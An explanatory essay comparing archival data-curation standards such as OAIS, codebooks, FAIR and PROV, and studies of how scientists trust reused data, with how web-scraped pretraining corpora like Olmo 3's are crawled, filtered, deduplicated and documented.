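# What scientific data curation can teach about documenting web-scraped pretraining corpora

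## What dataset documentation is for, and how a web corpus is made

Dataset documentation is written material that tells people who did not collect a dataset where the data came from, what each part means, what the people who assembled it changed, and which faults they know about. The collectors can often rely on memory, but other users depend on the documentation, so archives of scientific data ask for a lot of it before they accept a deposit. Large language models have created the same need on a much larger scale. Developers train them on trillions of words, mostly from web pages that other people wrote for other reasons, and nobody could read more than a small fraction of the text.

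### A survey as the simple case

Suppose a university team asks 2,000 households in one region what each spent on food in the past week. The team draws its addresses from a register of private homes, does all the interviewing in November, and afterwards deletes the records of 40 households whose answers look impossibly high. The team members are the dataset's *creators*, the people who collected it and made the choices that shaped it. An economist elsewhere who downloads the file three years later is a *reuser*, someone who works with a dataset they did not create. Often a *curator*, a professional who usually works at an archive, checks the file, describes it and keeps it usable for others.

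The economist wants to know whether large households spend less per head on food than small ones. The file will probably do for that, since the data for households of every size come from the same month. It is a poor choice for a second reuser, who wants the region's total spending on food for the year. One month cannot represent all twelve, people in care homes and student halls are missing, and some of the 40 deleted households may really have spent that much. The file's *fitness for purpose*, meaning whether it is good enough for one particular use, therefore differs between the two reusers. Because fitness depends on the use, the creators can only give each reuser the facts needed to decide, rather than simply certify the dataset as good.

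Some of those facts, such as the month of the interviews, are *metadata*, structured information about a dataset such as its source, date, format and licence. Others, such as the deletion of the 40 households, belong to its *provenance*, the record of where the data came from and what people have done to them since. The deletion is easier to lose unnoticed than the month, because a file with 1,960 rows looks complete. If the paperwork leaves it out, the second reuser can still ask the team, since one team made every choice and somebody on it probably remembers.

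### From web page to training text

A *pretraining corpus* is the large body of text on which developers first train a language model, before adapting it to any task. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on its open language models, gives enough detail to follow how such a corpus was made. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and ended with a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens.

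All 252.6 billion came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2007 using a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links to find more. The collection holds over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. The latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November 2026 and captured 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one named site), according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

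The crawler cannot fetch everything, so selection starts before any corpus builder has touched the text. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, explains that Common Crawl allocates its crawling effort mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for hosts that many others can reach in a few links. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, found almost no relation between how fully the crawler covered a host and how highly a standard filter rated its pages for pretraining. In each crawl examined, the crawler did not fetch an estimated tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses it already had. The crawler also truncates very long pages. The limit is now 5 MiB, but it was 1 MiB before March 2025, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Every crawl used for Olmo 3 predates the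 change.

The crawl leaves the best record of any step. Common Crawl publishes the raw responses, the failed requests, each site's instructions to crawlers, and an index with one row per captured page. According to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the index, each row gives the page's host, language, file type and fetch status. A separate index counts, for each host, the addresses the crawler had on record and the ones it fetched, so readers can at least see how many it missed.

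The next step is text extraction. A page's HTML mixes the article with menus, advertisements and layout code, and an extraction program has to infer which part is the article. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual programs rely on hand-written rules about page structure and link density, and that their results differ from one another across layouts. Extraction is meant to remove menus and footers, but it may also remove the publication date. *CORTEX* (2026) reports adding a second extractor because Resiliparse, the program the Olmo team used, does not reliably recover such metadata. In the survey, this would be like losing the column for the interview date. The loss is reversible in principle, because Common Crawl's archive keeps the original HTML, and anyone with the page's address and the crawl's name can extract the text again.

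To identify languages, a small classifier scores each document. The Olmo team kept documents that scored at least 0.65 for English, and this step removed 2.4% of the starting pool. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model, reports that the language step kept 0.83% of one crawl, removing more than 99%. Much of the difference comes from the order of the steps, though German is also rarer on the web than English. The German pipeline identified languages first, while the Olmo team did so near the end because the step is slow, after other rules had removed about four fifths of the documents. Readers need to know which steps came before a filter to interpret how much it removed.

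Those other rules are the *filters*, which decide which documents stay. In Olmo 3, rules against very short or very long documents removed 40% of the pool. Rules against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed 22%, and rules against internal repetition removed 12.5%. A blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed under 1%. Other builders use different rules. Yu and colleagues applied the rule sets of three well-known corpora to the same 17.69 billion tokens, and after deduplication the three results held 7.04 billion, 5.16 billion and 5.06 billion tokens.

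The only record of the rejected pages is normally a description of the rules and perhaps a count. Ostendorff notes that builders typically publish their corpora without the low-quality documents or the full range of classifier scores, and therefore had to return to the raw crawl and score some three million documents from scratch. The survey team could keep its 40 deleted households in a second file, but keeping the rejected data is harder for the Olmo team, whose filters removed 214 billion documents.

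Deduplication then removes copies, of which the web has a great many, partly because successive crawls visit the same pages. The Olmo team did this in three passes. The first compared a fingerprint of each document's full text and removed exact copies, which took the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. The second looked for near-copies. It broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and compared the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity,

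$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. Pairs at about 0.8 or above became candidates, and after a further check the team kept one document from each cluster, leaving 9.8 billion. The third pass worked inside documents, on repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more. It removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

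Deduplication discards the number of copies and the origin of the text, both of which a reuser might want. The Olmo team regards the number of copies as a weak sign of quality. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, while the pipeline in *CORTEX* keeps the earliest occurrence of an exact duplicate. If forty sites copy a news report, the surviving document may well carry the URL of one of those sites instead of the original publisher's.

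Losses on this scale are common, though the proportions vary with the starting material. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gives counts for a corpus built from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, where a builder who wants Portuguese text has less to discard.

| Pipeline | Documents at the start | After filters | After deduplication | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* (104 crawls, English) | 252.6 billion | 38.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
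| *From Data to Device* (one crawl, German) | 2.3 billion | 3.6 million | 1.9 million | 0.08% |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* (71 collections, Portuguese) | 1.65 billion | 731 million | 148 million | 8.9% |

After the steps covered by the Portuguese figures, quality classification and another round of deduplication, this time across the 71 collections, cut that corpus from 176 to 41 billion tokens.

The last step is mixing, in which the builder decides how much of each source to use in training. The Olmo team sorted its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, discarded the bottom 40% of each topic, and repeated the best documents up to seven times. To set the proportions, the team trained many small models on different mixes and used their scores to predict which mix would do best. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. The rest was mathematics,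 scientific papers and encyclopedias. No more than 3.15 billion web documents went into training, about one in eighty of those at the start. The team published the proportions and a reconstruction of the mix.

Even this detailed account has inconsistencies. The removals that *Olmo 3* lists for each filter add up to 216.9 billion documents, but the totals before and after filtering differ by only 213.9 billion. The three billion difference is larger than a whole monthly crawl. The percentages in the same list suggest that someone worked from a slightly different starting total. The main text also describes extracting text from Common Crawl's raw files, while the appendix describes starting from files that Common Crawl had already converted to plain text. These discrepancies do not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the corpus, but only the people who ran the pipeline can resolve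 them.

### The parties behind a web corpus

Those people could answer only some of the questions a reuser might have. The text began with a *page author*, who wrote a recipe or a complaint about a landlord for whoever might read it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count such authors among the "data workers" on whom language models depend, and observe that many of them do not know that their writing is in a corpus.

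The *site owner* is often someone else, a publisher or forum operator, who decides what surrounds the text and whether to ask crawlers to keep out. The *crawler*, usually Common Crawl, may be openly at odds with the owners. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping publishers' content and remove protected material from the datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*; Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

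The *corpus builder* then turns the crawl into a corpus, usually without having dealt with either the authors or the owners. Several builders may work in sequence. The Olmo team took its scientific papers with LaTeX source from the Proof-Pile-2 dataset, whose compilers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, describes pooling datasets from Hugging Face and skipping text extraction for them because earlier builders had often done some cleaning already. The later builder knows only as much about that cleaning as the earlier one wrote down.

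The *model trainer* may belong to the same organisation as the corpus builder, as with Olmo 3, or may have downloaded a finished corpus. *Whoever builds on the model* comes last in the chain, such as a company that turns it into software for writing up doctors' notes. Ziems and colleagues use clinical notes as an example of how far the effects reach, since patients depend on the system without ever using it. The company might want to know how much medical text the model learned from, how old it was and who wrote it.

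No single party can answer all of the company's questions about a web corpus. In the survey, one team chose the households, wrote the questions, recorded the answers and deleted the outliers. For a web corpus, separate parties made those choices, and most have never been in contact. Common Crawl chose the pages, the pages' writers chose the words, and the programmers of an extraction tool decided what counts as the main text. The corpus builder decided what to throw away, partly by rules that came from earlier corpora, and whoever set the training mix decided how often to repeat the remainder. The corpus builder comes closest to being the dataset's creator, but can explain only how it was assembled. The builder never learned who wrote a page, when they wrote it, or whether they knew the subject.

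Curators developed their practices for datasets like the survey, whose creators know what they did and can usually be found. Can the same practices work for a web corpus, whose builders never knew much of what documentation is supposed to record?

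## What data archives require before they accept and share a dataset

An archive that accepts a dataset has a duty to keep it usable for people who may open it decades later, when its creators have retired and the original software no longer runs. Nearly all of what archives ask of depositors serves this purpose.

### Making data understandable: the OAIS model

The standard description of an archive's duties is the Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System, or OAIS (CCSDS, 2012). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, whose members include NASA and the European Space Agency, developed the model in public forums, which is what "open" refers to. An OAIS archive may still restrict access to its data.

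The model defines a vocabulary and six duties for archives, but does not prescribe any software or file format. An archive must negotiate with the people who supply data, obtain enough control over the data to preserve it, decide which users it serves, make sure those users can understand the data without help, follow written preservation policies, and provide copies that users can trace to the original.

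Making data understandable requires *representation information*, which is whatever a person needs to turn a file's bits into something meaningful. *Defining the Designated Community* (Keitel and Mitcham, 2023) gives the example of a file of numbers that records the height of a river. A user has to know how the file separates one number from the next, and that each number is a height in metres. But the note explaining this is itself a file, perhaps a PDF in English, and someone who has no PDF reader or can't read English needs a further explanation. This chain of explanations could go on forever, so the archive has to decide where to stop.

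An archive need not document what its *designated community*, the users for whom it commits to keeping its data understandable, already knows. Keitel and Mitcham point out that an archive for geographers need not explain or supply mapping software, because geographers have it and can use it. CCSDS suggests that a scientific archive might assume a first-year graduate education in a related field. The archive must then supply everything else those users need, so that they never have to track down the people who made the data. An archive can therefore determine how much documentation is enough only for a particular group of users.

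Anyone may download data from NASA's Space Science Data Coordinated Archive, but the archive writes its documentation for people with a college-level scientific education or the equivalent. The general public falls outside its designated community, and staff do not usually help users who lack that background.

Few archives are this clear. Keitel and Mitcham report that in a quick poll at a 2022 event about designated communities, the vast majority of attendees said they had no definition of theirs. Archives that seek certification have to write one, often in a sentence or two, and many add the general public at the end to cover everyone else. Such a definition does little to help a curator decide what to explain. The current edition of the model, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), addresses this with "preservation objectives", specific things a user should be able to do with the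 data. For the food survey, one objective might be to calculate spending per head for households of each size. A curator could test this by asking an economist to do the calculation from the file.

Data creators often don't think to write down much of what users need, because it is so familiar to them. CCSDS's *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), a companion standard for data producers, asks them to record what "everyone knows". One of its examples is a comment in a program that it "will run on Cray-like machines". This may mean that the machine must use double-precision numbers by default, which a later programmer who has never seen a Cray would be unlikely to guess. Another example is the special number that a team uses to mark a missing value. The standard asks creators to collect such facts throughout a project, because some are available only while the work is going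 on. It also asks them to note other possible uses of their data. For instance, aerial images taken to map roads and buildings might be useful for studying cloud cover.

### Whether the data can be trusted

Archives also keep *preservation description information* so that users have reason to believe a file as well as understand it. CCSDS divides this information into five kinds, which the table applies to the food survey.

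| Kind | What the archive might record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The register of addresses, the deletion of 40 households, everyone who has held the file | A reuser takes 1,960 households for the full sample |
| Context | Why the team ran the survey and which other datasets relate to it | A reuser misses an earlier round that asked the same questions |
| Reference | A permanent identifier for this version | Two economists disagree because they unknowingly used different versions |
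| Fixity | A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents | A damaged or altered file passes for the original |
| Access rights | The licence and any promises of confidentiality | A reuser publishes details that identify a household |

Archivists distinguish three kinds of trust that such records can support. *Authenticity* means that a dataset is what it claims to be. CCSDS treats it as a matter of degree, judged on evidence that comes largely from provenance. *Integrity* means that the data are complete and that nobody has altered them without documenting the change. The checksum helps a later user verify this, because they can compute it again and compare the results. *Reliability*, roughly as the international records management standard ISO 15489 uses the word, means that the contents give a full and accurate account of the facts.

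A dataset can be authentic and intact but still unreliable. Suppose one of the food survey's interviewers stayed at home and invented fifty households. The file could still be authentic, since it is the one the team produced in November, and its integrity could be perfect. But the data would be unreliable, and no checksum could reveal that. An archive can vouch for authenticity and integrity largely from its own records after deposit. For reliability, it depends on what the creators did and how much they disclosed, which is one reason archives ask so many questions about method.

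### The curation lifecycle

OAIS mostly concerns what happens once data reach an archive. *The DCC Curation Lifecycle Model* (Higgins, 2008) covers a longer period, from the first plan to eventual disposal. The Digital Curation Centre (DCC), a British body that advises on research data, developed the model partly as a training tool. The model has eight sequential stages.

The first step is to *conceptualise*, or plan how to capture and store the data. The food survey's team might decide here how interviewers should record a refusal. Next comes *create or receive*. Creators attach metadata as they produce the data, and an archive that receives data follows a written policy on what it collects. At *appraise and select*, curators decide which data deserve long-term care, and at *ingest* they transfer those data into the archive.

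*Preservation action* keeps data authentic, reliable and usable, including through cleaning, validation and conversion into a suitable format. Curators then *store* the data securely and provide for *access, use and reuse*, sometimes restricting who can access it. The last stage, *transform*, creates new data from old. For example, an economist who extracts only the large households has made a new dataset, and its documentation should explain how it was made.

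Curators do some work throughout, such as describing the data, planning their preservation and keeping up with shared standards. They take other actions only when needed, such as migrating data to another format before the old one becomes unreadable, disposing of data they did not select, or reappraising data that fail validation.

The diagram makes curation look more routine than it is. Thomer, Akmon and colleagues (2022), in *The craft and coordination of data curation*, interviewed staff and examined work records at ICPSR, a University of Michigan archive with data from more than 16,000 social-science studies. They found that curators needed considerable skill and coordination to carry out even well-defined steps. Users of a well-curated file can't see how many inconsistencies somebody had to resolve, so funders can easily assume that the work costs nothing.

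### Deciding what to keep

At the *appraise and select* stage, an archive decides which datasets to keep. The Archaeology Data Service's *Selection and appraisal of data* states that keeping all digital data forever is neither possible nor desirable. *Appraisal Guidance for the Preservation of Research Data* defines appraisal as deciding whether a dataset has enough long-term value to merit the work of monitoring, managing, storing and providing access to it. An archive has to do this work every year for every dataset it keeps, so disks are only part of the cost.

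*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons for appraisal, the stage at which curators decide which datasets to accept. Appraisal reduces the amount of data curators must look after, makes retrieval more efficient, lets curators do preservation work in time, limits storage costs, and establishes whether the data can legally be stored and shared. A written appraisal policy sets out how curators make these decisions, so a depositor can see why the archive turned down a dataset, and two curators are more likely to treat similar datasets alike.

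Many such policies draw on *How to Appraise and Select Research Data for Curation* (Whyte and Wilson, 2010), which suggests seven criteria: relevance to the archive's mission, scientific or historical value, uniqueness, potential for redistribution, whether anyone could reproduce the data, the economic case, and full documentation. Historic England's *adapt selection and appraisal criteria* turns these into questions for archaeologists. One is whether looking after the data costs less than repeating the method, provided that the method did not destroy what it measured. The question therefore applies to a geophysical survey, which can usually be repeated, but not to the excavation of a trench.

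Historic England expects a dataset's documentation to be comprehensive and correct, and to cover the data's provenance and the circumstances in which people created and used it. Documentation is one of the criteria for keeping a dataset, so poor documentation can count against it, however interesting the contents.

The checklist from NERC (2025), the UK's Natural Environment Research Council, is more practical. Its questions include whether any restrictions would hamper reuse, whether the format is open, and whether people can read the data without specialist software. If the format is unsuitable, a further question is whether converting the data is feasible.

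These judgments may turn out to be wrong. Harvey (2007), in *Appraisal and Selection*, raises the problem of balancing the needs of current users against those of future users, who can't yet make their case. Curators can revise their judgments through *reappraisal*, a later evaluation of the data. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, curators schedule it when the data enter the archive. Reappraisal can lead to disposal, but CCSDS forbids ad hoc deletions and lets an archive delete data only under an approved policy.

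Bhardwaj and colleagues, who built a rubric from curation principles to assess machine-learning datasets, argue that machine learning lacks this stage because many of its subfields try to collect as much data as possible. This is only partly true of web corpora. The Olmo team discarded about 96% of its documents, which would be severe selection for any archive. But it did so by applying rules to billions of pages, whereas a curator judges each dataset individually. Corpus builders also seldom publish the pages they reject, so outsiders have little chance to reappraise the decision.

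### The codebook

Archives of social-science surveys developed the most detailed form of documentation, the *codebook*. It explains each variable in a dataset, how the creators measured it and how they marked missing values. The General Social Survey, which has interviewed American adults since 1972, includes a variable called HAPPY. Interviewers ask people how happy they are these days, taking everything together. For most of the survey's history its codebook gave these codes:

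| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very happy |
| 2 | Pretty happy |
| 3 | Not too happy |
| 8 | Don't know |
| 9 | No answer |
| 0 | Not applicable (for example, the interviewer did not ask) |

This documentation helps a reuser decide how to analyze the variable and which studies it suits. The numbers run from happy to unhappy, so a rising average means people are less happy. Anyone who calculates an average must first remove the 0s, 8s and 9s, which mark people who gave no answer. Otherwise a 9 would count three times as much as a 3, the code for "not too happy". The variable suits a study of how the share of very happy adults has changed. It is a poor match for a foreign survey that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, because no rule converts three verbal answers into eleven numbers.

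The entry alone is not enough for a reuser to compare 1972 with 1973. After 1972 the survey placed a question about marital happiness shortly before this one, and thinking about a marriage can affect what people say about their lives. The reuser has to look for this change in the survey's notes on question order.

Codebooks began as printed volumes that a person had to read. In 1995 ICPSR and other archives started the *Data Documentation Initiative* (DDI), publishing its first version in 2000. DDI gives each part of a codebook entry its own labelled field, including the wording of the question, the people who had to answer it, the codes, and which codes mean "missing". Software can then search the wording of questions across thousands of surveys, or automatically remove codes for missing answers, such as 8 and 9. ICPSR's studies contain nearly six million variables, according to Thomer and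 colleagues, which is too many for anyone to search by reading. A later version of DDI covers a study's whole life and records, for example, when a team reuses a question in another year.

### Checklists, principles and provenance records

A codebook suits data in rows and columns, but biologists needed other documentation for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Microarray results depend heavily on how the laboratory prepared the samples and adjusted the raw readings, and early papers often left this out. In 2001 a group of biologists published MIAME, short for "minimum information about a microarray experiment". It lists what researchers should provide so that others can interpret the results and potentially repeat the experiment: the raw and processed data, descriptions of the samples and the chip, the design of the experiment, and the laboratory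 and processing methods. Several journals made compliance a condition of publication. Other branches of biology then wrote minimum-information standards, which Choudhury, Huang and Palmer (2021), in *Updating the DCC Curation Lifecycle Model*, see as a response to the need for guidelines that fit a particular field.

The FAIR principles of 2016 are general because they apply to every field. Data should be *findable*, with a permanent identifier and an entry in a searchable index, and *accessible* through a standard method, which may include a login. The description should stay available even after the data are gone. Data should also be *interoperable*, using shared formats and vocabularies so that they combine easily with other data. To be *reusable*, they need a clear licence, detailed provenance and the documentation their field expects. The principles particularly emphasise that software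 should be able to find and use data without human help. They do not set a standard of quality, so data from a badly designed survey could meet all of them.

Borgman and Groth (2024), in *From Data Creator to Data Reuser*, object to FAIR's assumption that datasets are worth maintaining and will be reused. They argue that preparing data for release is skilled and expensive work, and that reuse may never happen. They would rather first ask who might reuse the data and for what, then base spending on the answer. This is close to the reasoning behind the designated community.

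For provenance, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the PROV model in 2013. It describes the history of data with three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing such as a file, an *activity* is something that happens to it, and an *agent* is whoever bears responsibility. In the food survey, the raw file of 2,000 households and the final file of 1,960 are entities, the cleaning is an activity, and the researcher who did it is an agent. PROV links them in a form that software can follow:

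- The cleaning *used* the raw file.
- The cleaning *generated* the final file.
- The final file *derives from* the raw file.
- The cleaning *was associated with* the researcher.

A reuser can trace the final file back through any number of steps. But the basic links show only that the data was cleaned. They don't include the spending threshold above which the researcher deleted households, or the reason for choosing it, unless somebody adds that information.

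### When new users arrive

Archives do not foresee every use of their data. The National Snow and Ice Data Center in Boulder, Colorado, holds satellite and field records of the frozen parts of the Earth. When new kinds of users began to arrive, the center recatalogued old data for them.

Specialists and newcomers need different descriptions of the same dataset. For example, some satellites estimate sea ice from the microwaves that the surface gives off, and in summer, pools of meltwater on top of the ice can look like open sea. Remote sensing specialists allow for this, but a biologist who wants to know where polar bears can walk in July may not know about it, and could conclude that there is less ice than there is. A description written for specialists therefore needs to explain the meltwater problem once biologists start using the data, even if the measurements haven't changed.

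Under OAIS, CCSDS expects an archive to keep checking that its community still understands the data, and to add explanations when the community changes. It also warns that the information needed for this becomes harder to obtain over time, so it suggests that archives consider a broad community from the start. The advice is sound, but following it takes more work because a broader community needs more explanation.

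### What these standards take for granted

All of this depends on the archive being able to question the data's creator. Under OAIS, the archive and the supplier of the data agree on what the supplier will hand over, including the documentation. For archived websites, where there may be no formal agreement, CCSDS allows the negotiation to be an exchange between a web crawler and a web server that determines what the crawler may take. (The text labels the crawler as the supplier and the server as the archive, apparently the wrong way round.) This exchange can establish permission, but it gives the archive nobody to question about the page.

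The standards also assume that a dataset has clear boundaries. Curators can give the food survey a checksum and an identifier because it is a definite set of files, and they can write a codebook because every household answered the same questions. Choudhury and colleagues describe the DCC lifecycle as fundamentally discrete and document-oriented, and recommend updating it for larger and more changeable data. A web corpus becomes a definite set of files once its builder releases it, so it can easily be given a checksum, but its billions of documents have no common list of variables for a codebook to explain.

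An archive must also identify a dataset's audience before it can decide what to explain. Borgman and Groth argue that nobody can document data so that everyone can reuse them forever. Yet the builder of a general-purpose corpus almost needs to do this, since the resulting model may be used to draft doctors' notes or answer questions about tax.

Finally, someone has to pay for curation. ICPSR employs its own curators, while many repositories leave the work to depositors. Borgman and Groth cite a study of Dutch heritage institutions in which staff accounted for 72% of the cost of archiving data. They also report that a large American study of Alzheimer's disease, which cost about $130 million a year, spent 10 to 15% of that, or at least $13 million a year, on sharing its data. By their account, Common Crawl was spending roughly $200,000 a year to maintain its entire collection of web pages.

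## How scientists judge data they did not collect

Archives ask for documentation because they expect later users to need it. Researchers have tested this expectation by interviewing, observing and surveying scientists who reuse data, and by counting downloads. The scientists value good documentation, but they also depend on their own experience in the field and often on a conversation with whoever collected the data.

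### How common reuse is

Estimates of how often scientists reuse data range from under 2% to over 50%. *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* (Cadwallader, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In two surveys, of 617 and 1,769 researchers, 52% and 54% said they reused data. Analysts who count formal citations of datasets get 9 to 16%, and one team that used its own detection method got 1.8%.

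Part of the gap arises because surveys count people, while the other methods count publications. Scientists also rarely cite data the way they cite articles, and some of the most widely reused data, such as genetic sequences, lack the identifiers that citation databases track. Cadwallader and colleagues, who work at the publisher PLOS and the company DataSeer, therefore trained a language model to detect data reuse in the text of articles. They applied it to the 4,475 research articles that PLOS published in the first three months of 2024, and it classed 43% as reusing data. The share ranged from 37% in the life sciences to 50% in the social sciences. In tests, the model's labels for reuse matched those of human annotators roughly four times in five. Most of its errors were missed cases, so the true figure is probably above 43%. For example, it might miss reuse by a team that sequenced its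 own samples but compared them with a public reference genome.

Estimates of how often scientists reuse data depend on what counts as reuse. Cadwallader and colleagues include scientists who return to their own data for a new purpose, and those scientists don't have to judge a stranger's work. Pasquetto, Randles and Borgman (2017), in *On the Reuse of Scientific Data*, point out that "reuse" usually implies someone other than the originator. They add that some surveys never define the word, and that researchers who do interviews and fieldwork tend to find much less reuse than surveys suggest. The PLOS figure is good evidence that reuse is common, but it doesn't show how scientists decide which data to trust.

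### What persuades a scientist to trust a dataset

The Dissemination Information Packages for Information Reuse (DIPIR) project studied that question in three fields. Its name comes from the OAIS term for what an archive hands to a user. Faniel and Yakel report in *Practices Do Not Make Perfect* that the team first interviewed 24 staff at repositories and museums and then, between 2011 and 2013, interviewed 43 social scientists, 22 archaeologists and 27 zoologists who reused data.

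The team then added a different second method for each field. It surveyed social scientists and analyzed 237 replies, made 13 observations of zoologists working with museum specimens, and collected 572,134 entries from the server logs of Open Context, an online repository for archaeology. The findings on trust come from the interviews. Two team members coded the same transcripts until they agreed well enough to work separately. Their agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

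Faniel and Yakel identified five "trust markers" that people considered when deciding whether to reuse a dataset. The fields they studied agreed on two and differed on the other three.

| Trust marker | Social scientists | Archaeologists | Zoologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the data | Mentioned often | Mentioned often | Mentioned often |
| Quality of the documentation | Mentioned often | Mentioned often | Mentioned often |
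| Original peer-reviewed publications about the data | Much less important | Much less important | Important |
| Signs that others have reused the data | Important | Not a factor | Less important |
| Reputation of the repository | Important | Not mentioned | Important |

People often judged a data producer by where they had trained or worked. One archaeologist trusted data from a handful of German universities, including Munich and Tübingen, because they teach people to work in a standardized way. The archaeologist could therefore judge a producer's habits before opening the file.

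Documentation partly served the same purpose. Reusers tended to pay more attention to how somebody had documented the data than to what the documentation covered. They looked for thoroughness, signs of professional practice and an absence of apparent errors. One zoologist lost confidence in some of the data after reading several collectors' field notebooks, because the notes suggested that the collectors had not been systematic enough. If reusers judge a team's work by its documentation, a careless team with one good writer could earn more trust than it deserves.

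Social scientists looked for earlier reuse of a dataset because previous users might already have found its faults. One interviewee trusted the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey of household finances that began in 1968, because many researchers had investigated its weaknesses. They had examined, for instance, how many people dropped out and whether the original sample still represented a country with more immigrants. Faniel and Yakel compare this scrutiny to peer review.

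Zoologists more often checked records against published research. If a record placed a mountain species by the sea, a zoologist would look up what others had written about that group of animals. Only someone who knows where the species normally lives would notice that the record looks odd.

Some of the differences between fields probably reflect what each has available. Social scientists have had data archives for more than fifty years, and ICPSR's staff gather most of what a user needs in one place, usually the codebook. Archaeology had few digital repositories when the team did its interviews, and the main ones were less than ten years old, so archaeologists may have had little basis for judging them by reputation. They also had no agreed vocabulary for describing finds. Excavation destroys the site, so later users depend on whatever maps, drawings, photographs and notes the excavators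 made, which may be in several places.

Even with good codebooks, about 40% of the social scientists also asked other people for information. Archaeologists relied on museum staff and on the original excavators. One archaeologist travelled to Tulsa for measurements missing from the published record, then went through the maps with the excavator because some of the descriptions were confusing. Zoologists can sometimes examine the animal itself, so they don't have to trust anyone's description. A scientist who uploads a DNA sequence to the public database GenBank may have misidentified the fish it came from, so one interviewee tried to see the original specimen, or at least a photograph, before relying on the sequence.

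The interviews have limits. The team recruited people through repositories, conferences and personal referrals, so most were scientists already involved in data reuse. Their accounts of what persuaded them may also differ from what actually did. And a marker that persuades people may not reliably indicate quality.

Faniel and Yakel cite a 2012 study by Levent Atici and colleagues that illustrates the last problem. Several archaeologists analyzed the same inadequately documented dataset and reached different conclusions. Each had decided that the data were trustworthy enough for the analysis they planned, and none would have had much reason for doubt if they had worked alone. The case shows that an expert's feeling that data are good enough is weak evidence that they are. It does not prove that the documentation caused the disagreement, because experts also disagree about well-documented data.

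The markers also leave out the knowledge that reusers already have. Ann Zimmerman, who studied ecologists, found that they drew on their own experience of collecting similar data. They needed this experience because ecologists measure many things in subtly different ways. Someone who has counted seedlings for a summer knows how two careful people can get different counts, and knows to ask how the counters handled the differences. Ixchel Faniel and Trond Jacobsen found something similar among earthquake engineers, who relied heavily on their own expertise to judge whether colleagues' data were accurate and suitable. The engineers also cared about the quality of the documentation, whether they could interpret the data, and whether the data applied to their problem. Good documentation helped the engineers, who already had the expertise to use it.

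### Comparison and new analysis

How much a reuser needs to know about a dataset depends on what they want to do with it. *If We Share Data, Will Anyone Use Them?* (Wallis, Rolando and Borgman, 2013) studied the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), an American research center that developed wireless sensors for observing things like rivers, birds and earthquakes. The study drew on ten years of fieldwork and 43 interviews, conducted in two rounds four years apart, with five people interviewed in both.

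Everyone Wallis and colleagues interviewed was willing to share at least some data. About half had received an outside request for data, and all but one of those had complied. But Wallis and colleagues warn that such willingness predicts little, because few scientists would now admit to an interviewer that they refuse to share. They contrast their results with an earlier survey of 1,329 scientists by Carol Tenopir and colleagues, in which 75% said they shared their data but only 36% said others could access the data easily.

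When CENS created a web page for datasets in 2005, its members posted seven. Wallis and colleagues found that only three linked to a page that properly described the data. One link pointed to a server that stopped working within two weeks. Nobody added another dataset, and the page disappeared in 2009.

In 31 of the 43 interviews, people said they used data they had not generated. One team checked official river readings before a field trip to see whether the banks would be under water. Another bought recordings of bird calls to test software that recognized species. A third placed its own sensor beside a government gauge and compared the two. Wallis and colleagues call these "background" uses, because the outside data helped with the work but did not supply the main evidence. In ten years they found no case in which outside data were the "foreground", the evidence for the research question.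 Nobody mentioned a request for data to replicate a study, although replication is one of the usual arguments for sharing.

Scientists need less trust in data they use for background. If the river reading is wrong, the team may waste a day, but its published results are probably unaffected. Most of the outside data also came from observatories such as the US Geological Survey, which collect the same measurements in the same way for years and expect strangers to use them.

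Pasquetto, Borgman and Wofford (2019), in *Uses and Reuses of Scientific Data*, combined the evidence from CENS with fieldwork at a second research consortium, which they call DataFace. They describe a range of reuse from *comparative* to *integrative*. In comparative reuse, a scientist uses somebody else's data as a reference, for example to calibrate an instrument. In integrative reuse, a scientist reanalyzes the data or combines them with other data to answer a new question.

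Comparative reuse was routine in both consortia and essential to the work. It requires what the three researchers call interactional expertise, knowing enough about the data to judge whether they suit a particular comparison. Integrative reuse was rare. It requires contributory expertise, the ability to do the kind of work the creators did. According to *Ok, we shared the data. Can we reuse it?*, a presentation of the findings on the National Academies' website, scientists would test a hypothesis on other people's data only in collaboration with the creators. Working with the creators, who already have the necessary expertise, is faster than acquiring it.

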